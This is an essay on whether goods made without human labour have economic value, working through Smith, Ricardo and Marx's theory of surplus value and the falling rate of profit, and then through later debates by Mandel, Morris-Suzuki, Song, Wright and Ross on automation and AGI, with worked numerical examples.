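# Automation, Demand and the Labour Theory of Value: Can Output Made Without Human Labour Have Economic Value?

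## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

The labour theory of value is a family of theories that explain value, and through it prices or profit, by the labour that production requires. Adam Smith and David Ricardo gave it its classical form, and Karl Marx built his account of capitalism on it. Automation is a difficult case for these theories because machines can make useful goods with little human work and, in principle, with none. Automation could also reduce demand, since most households live on wages and a firm that replaces its staff stops paying people who buy things.

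Xiaomi's smartphone factory in Beijing is a convenient example of highly automated production that still uses human labour. *Inside Xiaomi's Beijing factory* (Zhakiyanova, 2026) gives the company's figure of 81% automation and describes a phone leaving the line about every six seconds. Zhakiyanova, who visited the factory for Euronews, found about 220 people overseeing a single line, inspecting phones and stepping in when something went wrong. Huy Duc (2026), in *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds*, adds that workers load components into the machines and move finished phones to packaging. Popular accounts claim more automation, such as BGR's *Xiaomi's Dark Robot Factory Can Make A Phone Every Second Without People*, which describes assembly, inspection and material handling as running with no human intervention. The rate in its headline is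 also faster than the plant's stated capacity of ten million phones a year, or about one every three seconds.

In *Factory visit at Xiaomi*, Schmidt, who toured the plant at the company's invitation, compares a conventional line, where about 450 employees make 300 phones an hour, with Xiaomi's, where 220 employees make 600. If those employees all work at the same time, assembly labour has fallen from roughly 90 worker-minutes a phone to 22.

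Other sites come closer to having nobody there. *探访“黑灯工厂”* (Wu and Hong, 2026), a Xinhua report on "lights-out" factories, describes a Chinese ore-processing plant where robots and automated equipment handle everything from raw material to finished product. Staff run it from a control centre two kilometres away. In services, the company Skyfall AI bought three businesses and put an AI agent called Steve-001 in charge of them. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that monthly revenue at one of them rose 127.7%, while another was still 3% below its level at purchase. These figures don't show how much work people still do in the businesses.

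If the last of Xiaomi's 220 workers went home and the line kept running, would the phones have value? And if the whole economy were automated in this way, could anyone buy them when nobody earned wages? Answering one question does not answer the other. A person can believe that only labour creates value and still expect automated goods to sell as long as somebody has money, or think labour has nothing to do with value and still fear that sales will collapse.

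### Use value, exchange value and value

Much of the disagreement about whether automated goods have value comes from the word "value" having more than one meaning. Smith distinguished a thing's usefulness from its power to buy other things. Ricardo illustrated the distinction with water, which is indispensable but ordinarily buys nothing, and gold, which is of little use by comparison but buys a great deal. **Use value** is a thing's usefulness, whatever it sells for. A phone has use value because people can make calls with it. **Exchange value** is what a thing trades for, usually expressed as its price. A €500 phone has the same exchange value as two €250 bicycles.

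**Value** in Marx's sense is the socially necessary labour time a commodity represents, meaning the time needed to make it with the normal methods and skill of the day. If making a phone, including its parts, normally takes ten hours, its value is ten hours, and a slow worker who takes fifteen adds no extra value. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx gives the example of the power loom, which he thought had roughly halved the time needed to weave a given amount of yarn in England. Hand-loom weavers still worked as long as before, but an hour of their work now counted as only half an hour of social labour, so their cloth lost half its value.

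Marx distinguished this quantity from usefulness. Air and virgin soil are useful but have no value in his sense, because no labour went into them, and a useless object has none either, however long somebody spent making it. He also distinguished it from day-to-day price, and doubted that diamonds had ever sold for their full value. If people learned to make diamonds from carbon with little labour, he wrote, their value could drop below that of bricks. His further thesis, that machines only pass on their own value while workers add the surplus value from which profit comes, goes beyond these definitions. Economists who explain prices by marginal utility, the benefit a buyer gets from one more unit, do not use value in Marx's sense.

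### Smith and Ricardo on labour and price

The classical starting point is Smith's example of hunters in *Of the Component Parts of the Price of Commodities*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). If killing a beaver usually takes twice the labour of killing a deer, one beaver should exchange for two deer. A hunter who had to give up three deer for a beaver would do better to catch the beaver himself. Smith makes allowances for work that is unusually hard or skilled.

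Smith confined the rule to the "early and rude state of society", before anyone had accumulated capital or taken land into private ownership. An employer who advances wages and materials expects a profit in proportion to the sum advanced. Smith imagines two workshops, each with twenty workmen who cost £300 a year between them. One uses £700 of materials a year and the other £7,000. At a profit rate of 10%, their owners expect about £100 and £730, although they employ the same number of people. Landlords also charge rent, even for what grows wild. The price of most goods therefore divides into wages, profit and rent, and labour alone no longer determines it.

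In *Of the Real and Nominal Price of Commodities*, Smith also measures what a good is worth, to an owner who means to trade it, by the labour it can "purchase or command". For a buyer, as AdamSmithWorks' *Guidebook to the Wealth of Nations* explains, the measure is the labour that the purchase saves. Among the hunters, labour commanded equals labour embodied, since a beaver that took two hours exchanges for deer that also took two hours. Once there are profits, the two measures differ. If the wage is £20 an hour, a coat that needs ten hours of work, including the work on its materials, and sells for £240 embodies ten hours of labour but commands twelve. A phone made without human work at any stage would embody no labour, but at £400 it would still command twenty hours, provided there were people for hire at £20 an hour.

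In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817; third edition 1821), Ricardo criticised Smith for treating the labour used to make a good and the labour it can buy as equivalent measures. They would match only if a worker's pay always rose in step with what he produced, and Ricardo thought it did not. He argued that if better machinery cut the labour needed to make a worker's shoes and clothes to a quarter, their price would probably fall by 75%. Competition and population growth would then lower wages too, so the worker would not be able to buy four coats instead of one.

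Ricardo kept the embodied-labour account of value, in which the relative value of two goods depends on the relative quantity of labour needed to produce them, whatever that labour is paid. He also counted indirect labour, so the labour in a pair of stockings includes that of the people who grew the cotton, the sailors who shipped it, the spinners and weavers, the retailer, and part of the work of those who built the ship, the mill and its machines. He left out goods that nobody can reproduce, such as rare statues, old coins and certain wines, because scarcity alone sets their price.

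His other exception matters more for automation. A farmer and a clothier each employ 100 men at £50 a year, an outlay of £5,000, and the going profit rate is 10%. In the first year the farmer's men grow corn, which sells for £5,500, while the clothier's men build a machine, worth the same. In the second year both again employ 100 men, and the clothier's men now use the machine to make cloth:

- Corn: £5,000 × 1.10 = £5,500
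- Cloth: £5,000 × 1.10 + £5,500 × 0.10 = £6,050

The labour of the second year is identical, but the cloth sells for £550 more. Ricardo ignores wear and tear, so the difference is all profit on the money tied up in the machine. He makes the same point with an example that involves no machine. Forty men who finish a job in one year produce something worth £2,200, while twenty men who spend two years on another job produce something worth £2,310, because their employer has waited longer for his money.

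Ricardo considered this a modest correction. If wages rose enough to cut profits from 10% to 9%, the price of the cloth would fall only from £6,050 to £5,995, and he doubted that any rise in wages could move such prices by more than 6 or 7%. But if growing the corn took 80 men instead of 100, its price would fall from £5,500 to £4,400. Ricardo's theory included the exceptions from the start. The *Editor's Intro to Principles of Political Economy* quotes a letter of November 1816 in which the philosopher James Mill, having read Ricardo's draft, accepts the general principle "excepting in the cases which you except".

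### How national accounts record automated output

Government statisticians need a rule that works without a theory of where value comes from. They follow an international standard, the System of National Accounts. The UN's Economic and Social Council passed a resolution on the current version, *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025). ISWGNA (2024), the working group of international agencies that maintains the standard, reported that the 2025 version keeps the existing valuation principles and adds guidance on using the term "exchange values". Statisticians therefore value market goods at the price they sell for, regardless of how many hours of labour went into them.

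**Value added** is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. A bakery that turns £40 of flour and electricity into £100 of bread adds £60. The American definition, which DatasetIQ reproduces, splits value added into employees' pay, taxes on production less subsidies, and gross operating surplus. **Profit** is what the owners have left after they pay for inputs, wages, taxes and wear on equipment. If the bakery pays £30 in wages, £2 in tax and £8 for wear on its ovens, its profit is £20. The **labour share** is the part of income that goes to workers, here £30 out of £60, or 50%.

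Consider an invented phone maker that replaces all its staff with machines and keeps its price and its suppliers:

| £ million a year | With staff | Without staff |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 100 |
| Purchases from other firms | 60 | 60 |
| **Value added** | **40** | **40** |
| Wages | 20 | 0 |
| Taxes on production, less subsidies | 2 | 2 |
| Gross operating surplus | 18 | 38 |
| Wear on machines | 6 | 16 |
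| Profit after wear | 12 | 22 |
| Labour share of value added | 50% | 0% |

The automated phones enter the accounts at their selling price, as before, but because there are no wages to pay, all the value added goes to operating surplus and tax. The owners use the surplus to replace worn machines and to pay any rent on land and interest on loans. The table is based on an unchanged price. If rivals automated too and sales fell to £80 million with purchases unchanged, statisticians would record value added of £20 million. Statisticians value output that nobody sells, such as free state schooling, at what it costs to provide.

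A large non-wage share does not prove automation. The Central Statistics Office's *GDP by Incomes* (2026) puts Ireland's net operating surplus at 49% of gross value added. Ireland has plenty of workers, but foreign multinationals also book large profits there.

National accounts record past sales, so they cannot show whether buyers will have money next year. Two further terms help with that question. **Aggregate demand** is total spending on an economy's output by households, firms and government. If households spend £600 billion, firms £150 billion on new equipment and government £250 billion, aggregate demand is £1,000 billion, leaving foreign trade aside. The **marginal propensity to consume** is the share of an extra unit of income that a person spends. If a nurse spends £90 of an extra £100 and a wealthy shareholder spends £30, their propensities are 0.9 and 0.3.

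### Partial and full automation

Xiaomi's line is only partly automated, since each phone still takes 22 minutes of assembly work, though this is much less than 90. Even with no workers in the building, making the phone would still take labour. People elsewhere make the chips, write the software, build the robots and keep the power stations running, and Ricardo's method of counting the labour in stockings would include all of that work.

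As an invented example, suppose the parts in each phone take three hours of work, and each phone's share of the labour that built the assembly machines is another half hour. With 22 minutes on the line, the phone embodies nearly 3.9 hours of labour. Removing the line workers lowers this to 3.5 hours, a fall of about a tenth. It reaches zero only if nobody is needed to make the parts, the machines, or the machines that make those machines. **Full automation** means this limiting case, in which production, including the production of machines, uses no human labour.

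Ricardo calculated that if 80 men could make the cloth instead of 100, its price would fall from £6,050 to £4,950. He did not extend the calculation to no men at all, but if we do, the cloth still sells for £550, the profit on the machine. That profit depends on the machine being worth £5,500, the wages of the 100 men who built it plus 10%. If no one built the machine either, the calculation has no figure to start from. The rule that goods exchange in proportion to the labour they need fails at the same point. Two goods that need 0.02 and 0.01 hours of labour still exchange at one for two, but when neither needs any, the ratio is zero over zero and labour no longer determines their relative price.

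Partial and full automation also differ in their effect on wages. If the labour share falls from 50% to 30%, households have less pay to spend, and how much that matters depends on what the people who receive the rest of the income do with it. At full automation, no household lives on current wages, and every buyer relies on property income, public payments, savings or debt. An argument that requires labour or wages to be exactly zero therefore does not apply to a factory that is 81% automated, but it is already true in Beijing that a phone takes less assembly work than it used to.

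## Marx's case that machines pass on value and only workers add it

Ricardo treated the profit on a machine as an exception to his rule about prices. Marx wanted to explain where profit comes from, and he concluded that all of it comes from hired workers. If he was right, an economy with no workers could produce any quantity of useful goods and still make no profit.

### What the worker sells

If everything sells at its full value, a manufacturer who buys cotton, spindles and labour and sells the yarn should end up with the money he started with. To explain how manufacturers still make a profit, Marx argued that the worker sells **labour power**, his capacity to work for a day, rather than labour itself. The value of labour power is the labour time it takes to produce the food, clothing and housing that keep the worker fit for work.

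In Marx's example, a spinner's daily necessities take six hours to produce and cost 3 shillings, so an hour of labour corresponds to sixpence (a shilling was twelve pence). In six hours the spinner turns 10 lb of cotton into yarn. The cotton costs 10 shillings, wear on the spindle 2 and the wage 3, a total of 15. The yarn is also worth 15 shillings, of which 12 come from the cotton and spindle and 3 from the spinner's work, so the manufacturer gains nothing.

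But the manufacturer has bought a whole day of labour power, and the spinner can work for twelve hours. The cotton now costs 20 shillings, the wear 4 and the wage still 3, for a total of 27. The yarn is worth 30, because twelve hours of work have added 6. The extra 3 shillings are surplus value. On this account nobody has cheated, because the manufacturer paid the full value of the labour power and charged the full value of the yarn.

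Marx gives the example of a machine that is worth £1,000 and wears out in 1,000 days. The whole machine runs every day, but it passes only £1 a day on to the product. However useful it is, it can never pass on more value than it got from the labour that went into building it. Wind and water, which nobody made, pass on nothing. By the same rule, a machine built by other machines, from materials that nobody had to mine, would be useful like wind but pass on no value.

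Like the spinner, a machine may take little labour to maintain and do a great deal of work in return, but in Marx's theory it adds no new value. Marx defined value so that only human labour time counts. The spinner's twelve hours therefore count as twelve whatever his wage, while the hours a machine runs count for nothing. In his example, an invention lets a spinner spin 36 pounds of cotton in six hours instead of 6 pounds. The yarn now contains six times as much value from the cotton, but the spinner has still added only six hours of labour, so each pound of yarn gets a sixth of the new value it used to get. The theory of profit assumes that only human work counts in this way, and the reason for this requires a separate argument.

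### How the rate of profit falls

Marx called money spent on machines and materials **constant capital** (c), because its value reappears in the product unchanged. He called money spent on wages **variable capital** (v), because workers add more value than they are paid in wages. The excess is **surplus value** (s), and the product is worth c + v + s. The **organic composition of capital** is c/v, which rises as machines replace workers. The **rate of profit** is s/(c + v), the surplus value divided by everything the employer spent.

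Suppose that an employer always advances 150, that the capital is all used within the year, and that workers always add twice the value of their wages, so that s equals v:

| c | v | s | Value of product | c/v | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 200 | 2 | 33.3% |
| 140 | 10 | 10 | 160 | 14 | 6.7% |
| 150 | 0 | 0 | 150 | – | 0% |

Each worker in the second row yields as much surplus value as each worker in the first, but the second row has only a fifth as many workers. In the third row, the employer spends 150 and sells the output for 150.

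There is a limit to how much an employer can gain by making the remaining workers work harder or paying them less. The workers in the second row add 20 of new value and receive 10 of it. If they worked for nothing, the employer would collect 20 on an outlay of 140, a rate of 14.3%, which is still less than half the rate he started with. *Capital Vol. III*, which Friedrich Engels put together from Marx's manuscripts and published in 1894, makes the same point by comparing two labourers who work twelve hours a day with 24 who each do two hours of surplus labour. The two could not produce as much surplus value as the 24 "even if they could live on air", because they work only 24 hours in total, while the 24 do 48 hours of surplus labour.

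The 150 in the third row is the value of machines and materials that people once made. If no human labour had gone into those either, c would also be zero, and the rate of profit would be zero divided by zero. The third row therefore describes an economy that no longer employs workers but still uses capital made when it did.

In Marx's own example in *Capital Vol. III*, the rate of profit falls without any cut in the workforce. Wages and surplus value each stay at 100 while constant capital grows from 50 to 400, and the rate of profit falls from 66⅔% to 20%. He expected the number of workers to rise as capital grew. In another of his examples, the working population grows from two million to three million while constant capital grows from four million to fifteen million. The surplus value going to capitalists as a class rises by half, from two million to three million, but the rate of profit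 halves, from 33⅓% to 16⅔%.

Automation that cuts the total amount of work is a harsher case, because the rate and the total both fall. Marx considered this case briefly, writing that a development which reduced the absolute number of labourers would cause a revolution, since it would leave most of the population with no place in production.

### Why each firm automates anyway

Marx had to explain why employers are so keen to replace workers with machines if doing so destroys the source of profit. He argued that, just as a slow worker's extra hours add no value, an hour of faster-than-average work adds more value than an ordinary hour, so a firm that is faster than the rest earns extra profit.

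In his example, a worker makes 12 articles in a twelve-hour day. Each article uses up sixpence of materials and equipment, and the day's work adds 6 shillings in all, so an article is worth a shilling. The day's wage is 5 shillings. One capitalist then finds a way to make 24 articles in a day. His articles contain only ninepence of value each, but the market still values them at a shilling, because that is what they cost everybody else. To sell twice as many he lowers the price to tenpence. The rates in the last row below divide his figures for surplus value by the day's outlay:

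| Per worker per day | Before | One firm innovates | All firms have the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| Price of each | 12d | 10d | 9d |
| Sales | 12s | 20s | 18s |
| Materials and equipment | 6s | 12s | 12s |
| Wage | 5s | 5s | 5s |
| Surplus value | 1s | 3s | 1s |
| Surplus value / outlay | 9.1% | 17.6% | 5.9% |

The innovator triples his surplus value while undercutting his rivals, who have to copy him or lose their customers. Once they have all done so, the price falls to ninepence, the extra profit disappears, and everyone earns a lower rate of profit than before the innovation. No one chose this outcome, and no single firm could have avoided it by refusing to innovate.

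The last column depends on the wage staying at 5 shillings. If workers buy the article, and similar improvements make their other necessaries cheaper, the value of labour power falls too. With a wage of 3 shillings, the surplus value in the last column would be 3 shillings on an outlay of 15, or 20%. Marx called the gain from cheaper necessaries relative surplus value, and used it to explain why capitalists as a class benefit from rising productivity. The example therefore doesn't prove that the rate of profit must fall. The Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio later argued that, if real wages stay the same, a method that cuts costs for the firm introducing it cannot lower the general rate of profit.

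Employers also compare the machine's cost with the wages it saves, and wages pay for only part of the labour it replaces. *Capital Vol. III* illustrates this in a passage that Engels reworked from Marx's notes. An article contains 18 shillings of materials and wear, 2 shillings of wages and 2 shillings of surplus value, so it is worth 22. A new machine would halve the labour but add a shilling of wear. The article's value would fall to 19 + 1 + 1 = 21 shillings, which means society would spend less labour on it. But the employer's costs would stay at 20 shillings, so he has no reason to buy the machine. On Marx's account, cheap labour therefore slows automation, even where automation would save work overall.

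### What slows the fall

Marx thought the harder problem was to explain why the rate of profit had not fallen faster, since industry had acquired so much machinery in the previous thirty years. *Capital Vol. III* lists six counteracting influences, which is why he called the fall a tendency rather than a steady decline.

Two of them concern the workers who remain. Employers can lengthen the day or speed up the work, and they can push wages below the value of labour power. A third is that the rise in productivity that multiplies machines also makes each one cheaper. If the machines and materials in the second row of the first table cost 65 instead of 140, with wages still at 10, the rate of profit would be 13.3%, double the original 6.7%. Foreign trade also makes machinery and the goods workers live on cheaper, and capital invested abroad may earn a higher rate.

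Unemployment also works against the fall in the rate of profit. People who have lost their jobs are cheap to hire, so some trades put off mechanising, and new trades that use mostly living labour start up, especially in luxuries. The sixth influence is the growth of share capital. Investors in very capital-heavy businesses such as railways accept a dividend below the average rate of profit. Marx left these businesses out of the average, which would be lower if they were included.

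These influences don't all survive full automation. Longer hours, lower wages and labour-intensive new trades require workers. Cheaper machinery can raise the rate of profit on existing surplus value, but it can't produce surplus value without workers. So the case for an eventual limit is simpler than the case for a long historical decline, which even readers sympathetic to Marx dispute. Reading Capital's *The Law Itself*, a commentary on the chapter, notes that the Marx scholar Michael Heinrich rejects the law and that others have replied to him.

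### How a firm with few workers earns a profit

So far, a firm that employs hardly anybody should earn hardly any profit. This is plainly not what happens in business, and Marx did not think it was. *Capital Vol. III* takes five industries, each with a capital of 100, and a rate of surplus value of 100%:

| Capital | Surplus value made | Profit received | Price minus value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. 80c + 20v | 20 | 22 | +2 |
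| II. 70c + 30v | 30 | 22 | −8 |
| III. 60c + 40v | 40 | 22 | −18 |
| IV. 85c + 15v | 15 | 22 | +7 |
| V. 95c + 5v | 5 | 22 | +17 |

If goods sold at their values, the third industry would earn 40% and the fifth 5%. Investors would move money from the fifth to the third, raising prices in the fifth and lowering them in the third until both earned the same rate of profit. The five industries make 110 of surplus value on a capital of 500, so the common rate is 22%. Marx called the resulting prices, cost plus the average profit, **prices of production**. The fifth industry sells its goods for 17 more than their value and so receives surplus value that workers in other industries produced. Marx compared capitalists to shareholders in one company, each of whom draws a dividend in proportion to his stake, whatever his own department made.

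Adding a sixth industry to Marx's table, with a capital of 100 and no workers, leaves the total surplus value at 110. That surplus is now spread over a capital of 600, so the average rate of profit falls from 22% to 18.3%. The automated industry earns this average rate even though it produced none of the surplus value. A plant like Xiaomi's could therefore be very profitable without contradicting Marx, and a single firm's accounts cannot settle whether he was right. His theory does imply that the economy's total profit depends on the total labour its firms employ. The economist Ian Steedman objected that one can calculate prices and the rate of profit directly from physical inputs and wages, without using labour values.

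In *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, the economist Branko Milanovic (2026) applies Marx's prices of production to AI. He starts with the apparent contradiction that Marx's theory implies AI will make profits vanish, while most people expect it to raise them. He resolves it by dividing the economy into two sectors. One is almost fully automated, and the other consists of work that only people can do or that customers prefer people to do, such as nursing, coaching, fine cooking, tending bar and the best teaching. He thinks AI will raise demand for this work. For example, few people would value an AI-generated ice skater as much as a human one. The second sector has little machinery and a large wage bill, so it generates a great deal of surplus value. Because rates of profit equalise across sectors, the automated sector receives a share of this surplus value in proportion to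 the capital invested there.

In an economy with 1,400 of constant capital and 600 of wages, where surplus value always equals wages, the rate of profit is 600/2,000, or 30%. Suppose half the capital moves into a sector with no workers and the other half into human services, with 200 of constant capital and 800 of wages. Surplus value is then 800, the rate of profit is 40%, and the automated sector collects 400 without employing anyone. Milanovic's claim that the rate of profit may even go up is therefore correct in Marx's terms. But the wage bill had to rise from 600 to 800, so at unchanged wages the human sector had to employ a third more workers than the whole economy did before. If the human sector spent only 300 of its 1,000 of capital on wages, the rate of profit would be 15%.

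So the argument only works if the human sector grows fast enough to cancel the fall in labour elsewhere. Milanovic acknowledges that the rate of profit tends to zero if the automated sector takes over the whole economy. He also reaches this conclusion by arguing that nobody would have the wages to buy the output. Marx had already included new labour-intensive trades in his list of counteracting influences, though he added that they "by degrees pass through the same evolution" as the older ones. Whether nursing or cooking will follow depends on technology and taste, so the theory cannot predict it.

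### Mandel's limit and Morris-Suzuki's reply

The Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel took this reasoning furthest, arguing in *Late Capitalism* (1972) that automation brings capitalism to its "absolute inner limit". As machines remove living labour from production, the total amount of surplus value must shrink, as well as the rate of profit. He distinguished partly automated industries, which still produce surplus value, from fully automated ones, where it "hardly continues to be produced at all" (quoted in Social Theory Applied). On his account, fully automated industries can draw on surplus value produced in the others, so capitalism is compatible with some automated industries but not with the automation of all industry and agriculture.

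Mandel also inferred that automation could not spread to the whole of production while capitalism lasted. This claim is much stronger than the first, and it fits badly with Marx's example of the innovator. Each firm gains by automating even if total surplus value falls, so the fall by itself gives no firm a reason to stop. Something else would be needed to hold automation back, such as profits too low to pay for new machines.

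Tessa Morris-Suzuki (1984), a historian of Japan, replied in the *New Left Review* article *Robots and Capitalism* with evidence from the country that was then adopting robots fastest. She reports that Japan had about 3,000 robots in 1978 and more than 19,000 in 1982. Between the mid-1970s and 1982, its workforce grew by about 8% and its manufacturing workforce by 3%. Average manufacturing hours rose, and the company profit rate stayed between 5% and 6%. She acknowledged that this did not refute Mandel, because the robots were few and recent, and employers might have been making up the difference by exploiting part-time and contract workers.

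She argues instead that automation moves the source of surplus value. She opens with the image of a skilled spray painter guiding a robot's arm through a job, after which the robot can repeat his movements indefinitely. Software separates a worker's knowledge from the worker, and a firm can own the software and run it on any number of machines. Living labour then moves out of the factory and into writing and improving the instructions. This is still wage labour, and employers still get more hours of it than they pay for.

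But software does not wear out. If a program takes 10,000 hours to write and controls the production of 10,000 goods, each contains an hour of programming. If it goes on to produce a million goods, each contains 36 seconds. Unless a firm can keep its method to itself, rivals will adopt it, and the product's value and the firm's profit will fall. The firm must then keep developing new programs or products. Morris-Suzuki called the result a "perpetual innovation economy". She pointed out that Japan had one technical or professional worker for every 5.8 production workers in 1960 and one for every 3.4 in 1982. These figures fit her argument, but they measure the mix of occupations, not the source of surplus value.

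Mandel had anticipated the idea that laboratories would replace factories as the place where workers create value. He answered that capitalism depends on a hierarchy between mental and manual work and "could never afford to transform all workers into scientists". Morris-Suzuki replied that most of the new workers would be nothing like scientists. Firms were already splitting design, programming and research into routine tasks, much as the assembly line had split up craft work. She cites a software package that left architects arranging ready-made elements along a corridor on a screen. In her account, the hierarchy survives, with a few planners at the top and data compilers at the bottom who are as badly paid as many skilled manual workers.

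She agreed with Mandel that capitalism could not survive the automation of everything, including services. She also expected automation to reach the work of innovation, one task at a time, and wrote that Mandel's limit "recedes, but does not disappear". Her argument explains how capitalism could last a long time with nearly empty factories, but it gives much less reason to expect this if machines can also write the software.

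### Song's model of near-complete replacement

Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, puts that last case into equations. Zichen Song, a computer scientist, models the spread of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost any work people do. The central formula is:

s = (φ − w)(1 − α)L

Here L is the total number of labour tasks in the economy, and α is the share of them, from 0 to 1, that firms have handed over to AGI. People do the remaining (1 − α)L tasks. Each unit of human labour creates new value φ (phi) and is paid a wage w, so the surplus value per unit is φ − w. In Song's numerical example, w is 1 and φ works out at 2.2. With 100 tasks and no AGI, total surplus value is 1.2 × 100 = 120. If AGI takes over 90 of the tasks, the total falls to 12.

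The rate of profit divides s by three kinds of capital: the wages of the remaining workers, the cost of the AGI that does the rest, and the machinery that existed before, which Song sets at 40. Song also separates what AGI could do from what firms adopt. Adoption is slow until AGI costs no more than a worker, and even then it lags behind. Selected points from the simulation, whose unit of time Song leaves unspecified, are:

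| Time | Share of tasks done by AGI | Surplus value | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 120.0 | 85.7% |
| 31.2 (AGI costs the same as a worker) | 16.2% | 137.4 | 77.8% |
| 39.7 (AGI could do 99% of tasks) | 87.8% | 21.7 | 25.5% |
| 49.0 (AGI does 99% of tasks) | 99.0% | 2.0 | 4.6% |

Surplus value rises at first because the number of tasks grows by 1% per unit of time and there are more jobs. Human labour shrinks once AGI takes over the remaining human tasks at a faster rate than the total number of tasks grows. This takes a smaller rise in AGI's share as adoption proceeds. When AGI already does 90% of the work and tasks grow by 1%, a rise of just over a tenth of a percentage point is enough.

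The fall in the rate of profit is less certain than the fall in surplus value. It depends on the old machinery keeping its value of 40 for ever, although by Marx's rule machinery that AGI rebuilt without human help would pass on no value. Without the 40, the rate of profit in Song's figures drops from 120% to 48% at time 39.7, then climbs to 74% at time 49.0 and nearly 120% at time 59, because AGI gets cheaper faster than the wage bill shrinks. This is an extreme case of what Marx called the counteracting influence of cheaper machinery. By then surplus value is only about 0.13, so capitalists would be earning that high rate on very little capital.

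Surplus value disappears in Song's model because Song explicitly assumes that AGI passes on value and creates none. The formula multiplies everything by the amount of human labour, so when human labour is zero, surplus value must be zero too. The model shows what Marx's claim about machines implies, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true. If AGI instead added 2.2 of new value per task, as Song's workers do, surplus value across 100 tasks would rise from 120 with no AGI to 220 with AGI doing every task, because the total new value would be the same and none of it would go to wages.

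## Whether a thinking machine could do a worker's part in Marx's theory

Marx and Song both assume that machines create no value, and their arithmetic doesn't explain why. The difficulty is easiest to see in a thought experiment by Wright (2021), who wants to defend Marx. Wright's article in the Marxist magazine *Cosmonaut*, *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, adapts the mathematician Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, in which people exchange written messages with a partner they cannot see and try to tell whether it is human.

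Wright imagines a taxi driver in a closed box. Passengers tell the box where to go and pay by card. The company then replaces the driver with a robot that drives exactly the same way and costs as much to build and maintain as the driver earned. Suppose the cab takes £200 a day in fares, uses £60 of fuel and wear, and pays its driver £100, which leaves the company £40. With the robot, the company has the same costs and still keeps £40. Marx would have called that £40 surplus value when a person did the driving, but now he would have to trace it to workers in other firms.

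Marx's prices of production allow for this, but only on the assumption that the driver's hour creates value and the robot's does not. Marxists have defended that assumption in several ways, and two imagined machines help to test their defences. One is an AI that matches every human skill but belongs to a company, as robots do now. The other has the same skills but owns itself and works for a wage.

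### The human work behind the machine

Some Marxists deny that the robot works alone. In *Ian Wright Responds on Machines and Value*, Wright quotes a reader called Rudy, who argued that the taxi company is only hiding its human labour. People maintain the robot, rescue it when it gets stuck, and devise and carry out any change to the business.

Several writers have made the same point about AI. Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, mentions Astra Taylor's "The Automation Charade", Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's *Ghost Work* and Lilly Irani's "The Hidden Faces of Automation", which describe the people who clean data, monitor computations and maintain systems that firms present as automatic. In Marx's theory, all this work gives the AI's output value, provided it is socially necessary.

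Each answer could still contain very little value. If labelling data, engineering and upkeep take a million hours of work a year, and the system answers a billion questions in that time, each answer contains 3.6 seconds of labour. If a person would have needed ten minutes, the system has cut the labour by more than 99%, which also reduces the surplus value that employers could draw from it.

In *Inhuman Power* (2019), the book Khreiche reviews, Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff agree that employers use talk of automation to intimidate workers, but they think the literature on hidden labour underestimates what AI can do. They think data cleaners and data scientists may both be working themselves out of a job. Kirk, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, likewise accepts that AI now depends on vast amounts of such "ghost work", but adds that a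 truly general AI could do that work too. If an AI had every human skill, the argument from hidden labour would therefore rest only on labour done in the past.

Wright also raises an objection that applies even today. Human labour is present in every production process, but so are machines. The mechanic who repairs the robot taxi, for example, uses a workshop full of tools. Labour's presence therefore cannot show that it alone creates the profit.

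### Skills that machines lack

Marx distinguished human work from other kinds. In *Capital Volume One*, he wrote that the worst architect differs from the best bee because the architect has built the cell in his mind before he builds it in wax. In *Humans, Robots and Values* (2016), Karen Renaud and Paul Cockshott, computer scientists at the University of Glasgow, doubt that modern biology supports this distinction. They cite Darwin's report of chimpanzees cracking nuts with stones, and of baboons that rolled so many rocks at a hunting party that they closed a mountain pass for a time. They also cite experiments in which spiders worked out a route from the top of one pencil to prey on another pencil.

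Smith had drawn no such line. He classed the upkeep of a farmer's "labouring cattle" and "labouring servants" alike as circulating capital, which earns the farmer a profit when he parts with it. But he classed the price of the cattle themselves with the farmer's tools. A company could account for a robot's electricity and purchase price in the same way.

Renaud and Cockshott think the real difference is that only humans combine hands, language and an ability to understand other people's minds. A horse can pull but cannot spin or tend a ship's sails, whereas people can do almost any task, if not always very well. Turing's universal machine has a similar range in calculation, since a single design can run any other computer's program. A universal machine for physical work proved harder to build. A cloth-folding robot in their department weighed a ton, and the university had to reinforce a seventh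 floor to hold it. They concluded in 2016 that robots would not seriously threaten to replace people in the labour market until somebody built a universal one. At that point, they wrote, human labour would stop regulating prices. In their view, then, labour's special place depends on the state of technology.

Wright's own answer also rests on human versatility, but he gives most weight to invention. He argues that people have "universal causal powers", because they can work harder or find better methods in any kind of work, whereas a machine has only the particular powers its makers gave it. To show this, he continues the taxi experiment over a longer period. Uber has switched to robots while Lyft has kept its human drivers, and people start wanting restaurant meals at home. The human drivers notice and deliver food between fares, and Lyft's profits rise above Uber's.

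This explains how profits change, which Wright says is the subject of Marx's theory. It does much less to explain existing profit, since Marx's spinner produces surplus value even on days when he invents nothing and works no faster than the day before.

The argument does not exclude all machines. In his letter, Wright considers robot taxis that can spot new markets, and replies that people would still have to upgrade or replace them. In the original article, he allows that advanced machines might create surplus value for a time before becoming obsolete. He calls these "hybrid capital", and expects the difference between human and machine labour to disappear eventually. An AI agent that runs businesses, like Steve-001, already has the job of noticing what his robot taxis miss. An AI that matched every human skill would fully meet his condition, whether or not a company owned it.

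### Value as a relation between people

In *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Cosmonaut*, Peter Ross (2023) replied that Marx had never held this theory. He cites the *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, in which Marx mocked the idea that labour has a "supernatural creative power" and named nature as a source of useful things too. Ross also accuses Wright of confusing output with profit, since a firm that produces more while wages rise may earn less. Surplus value comes from wage labour under capitalism, a relation between people who own the means of production and people who must sell their labour power to them.

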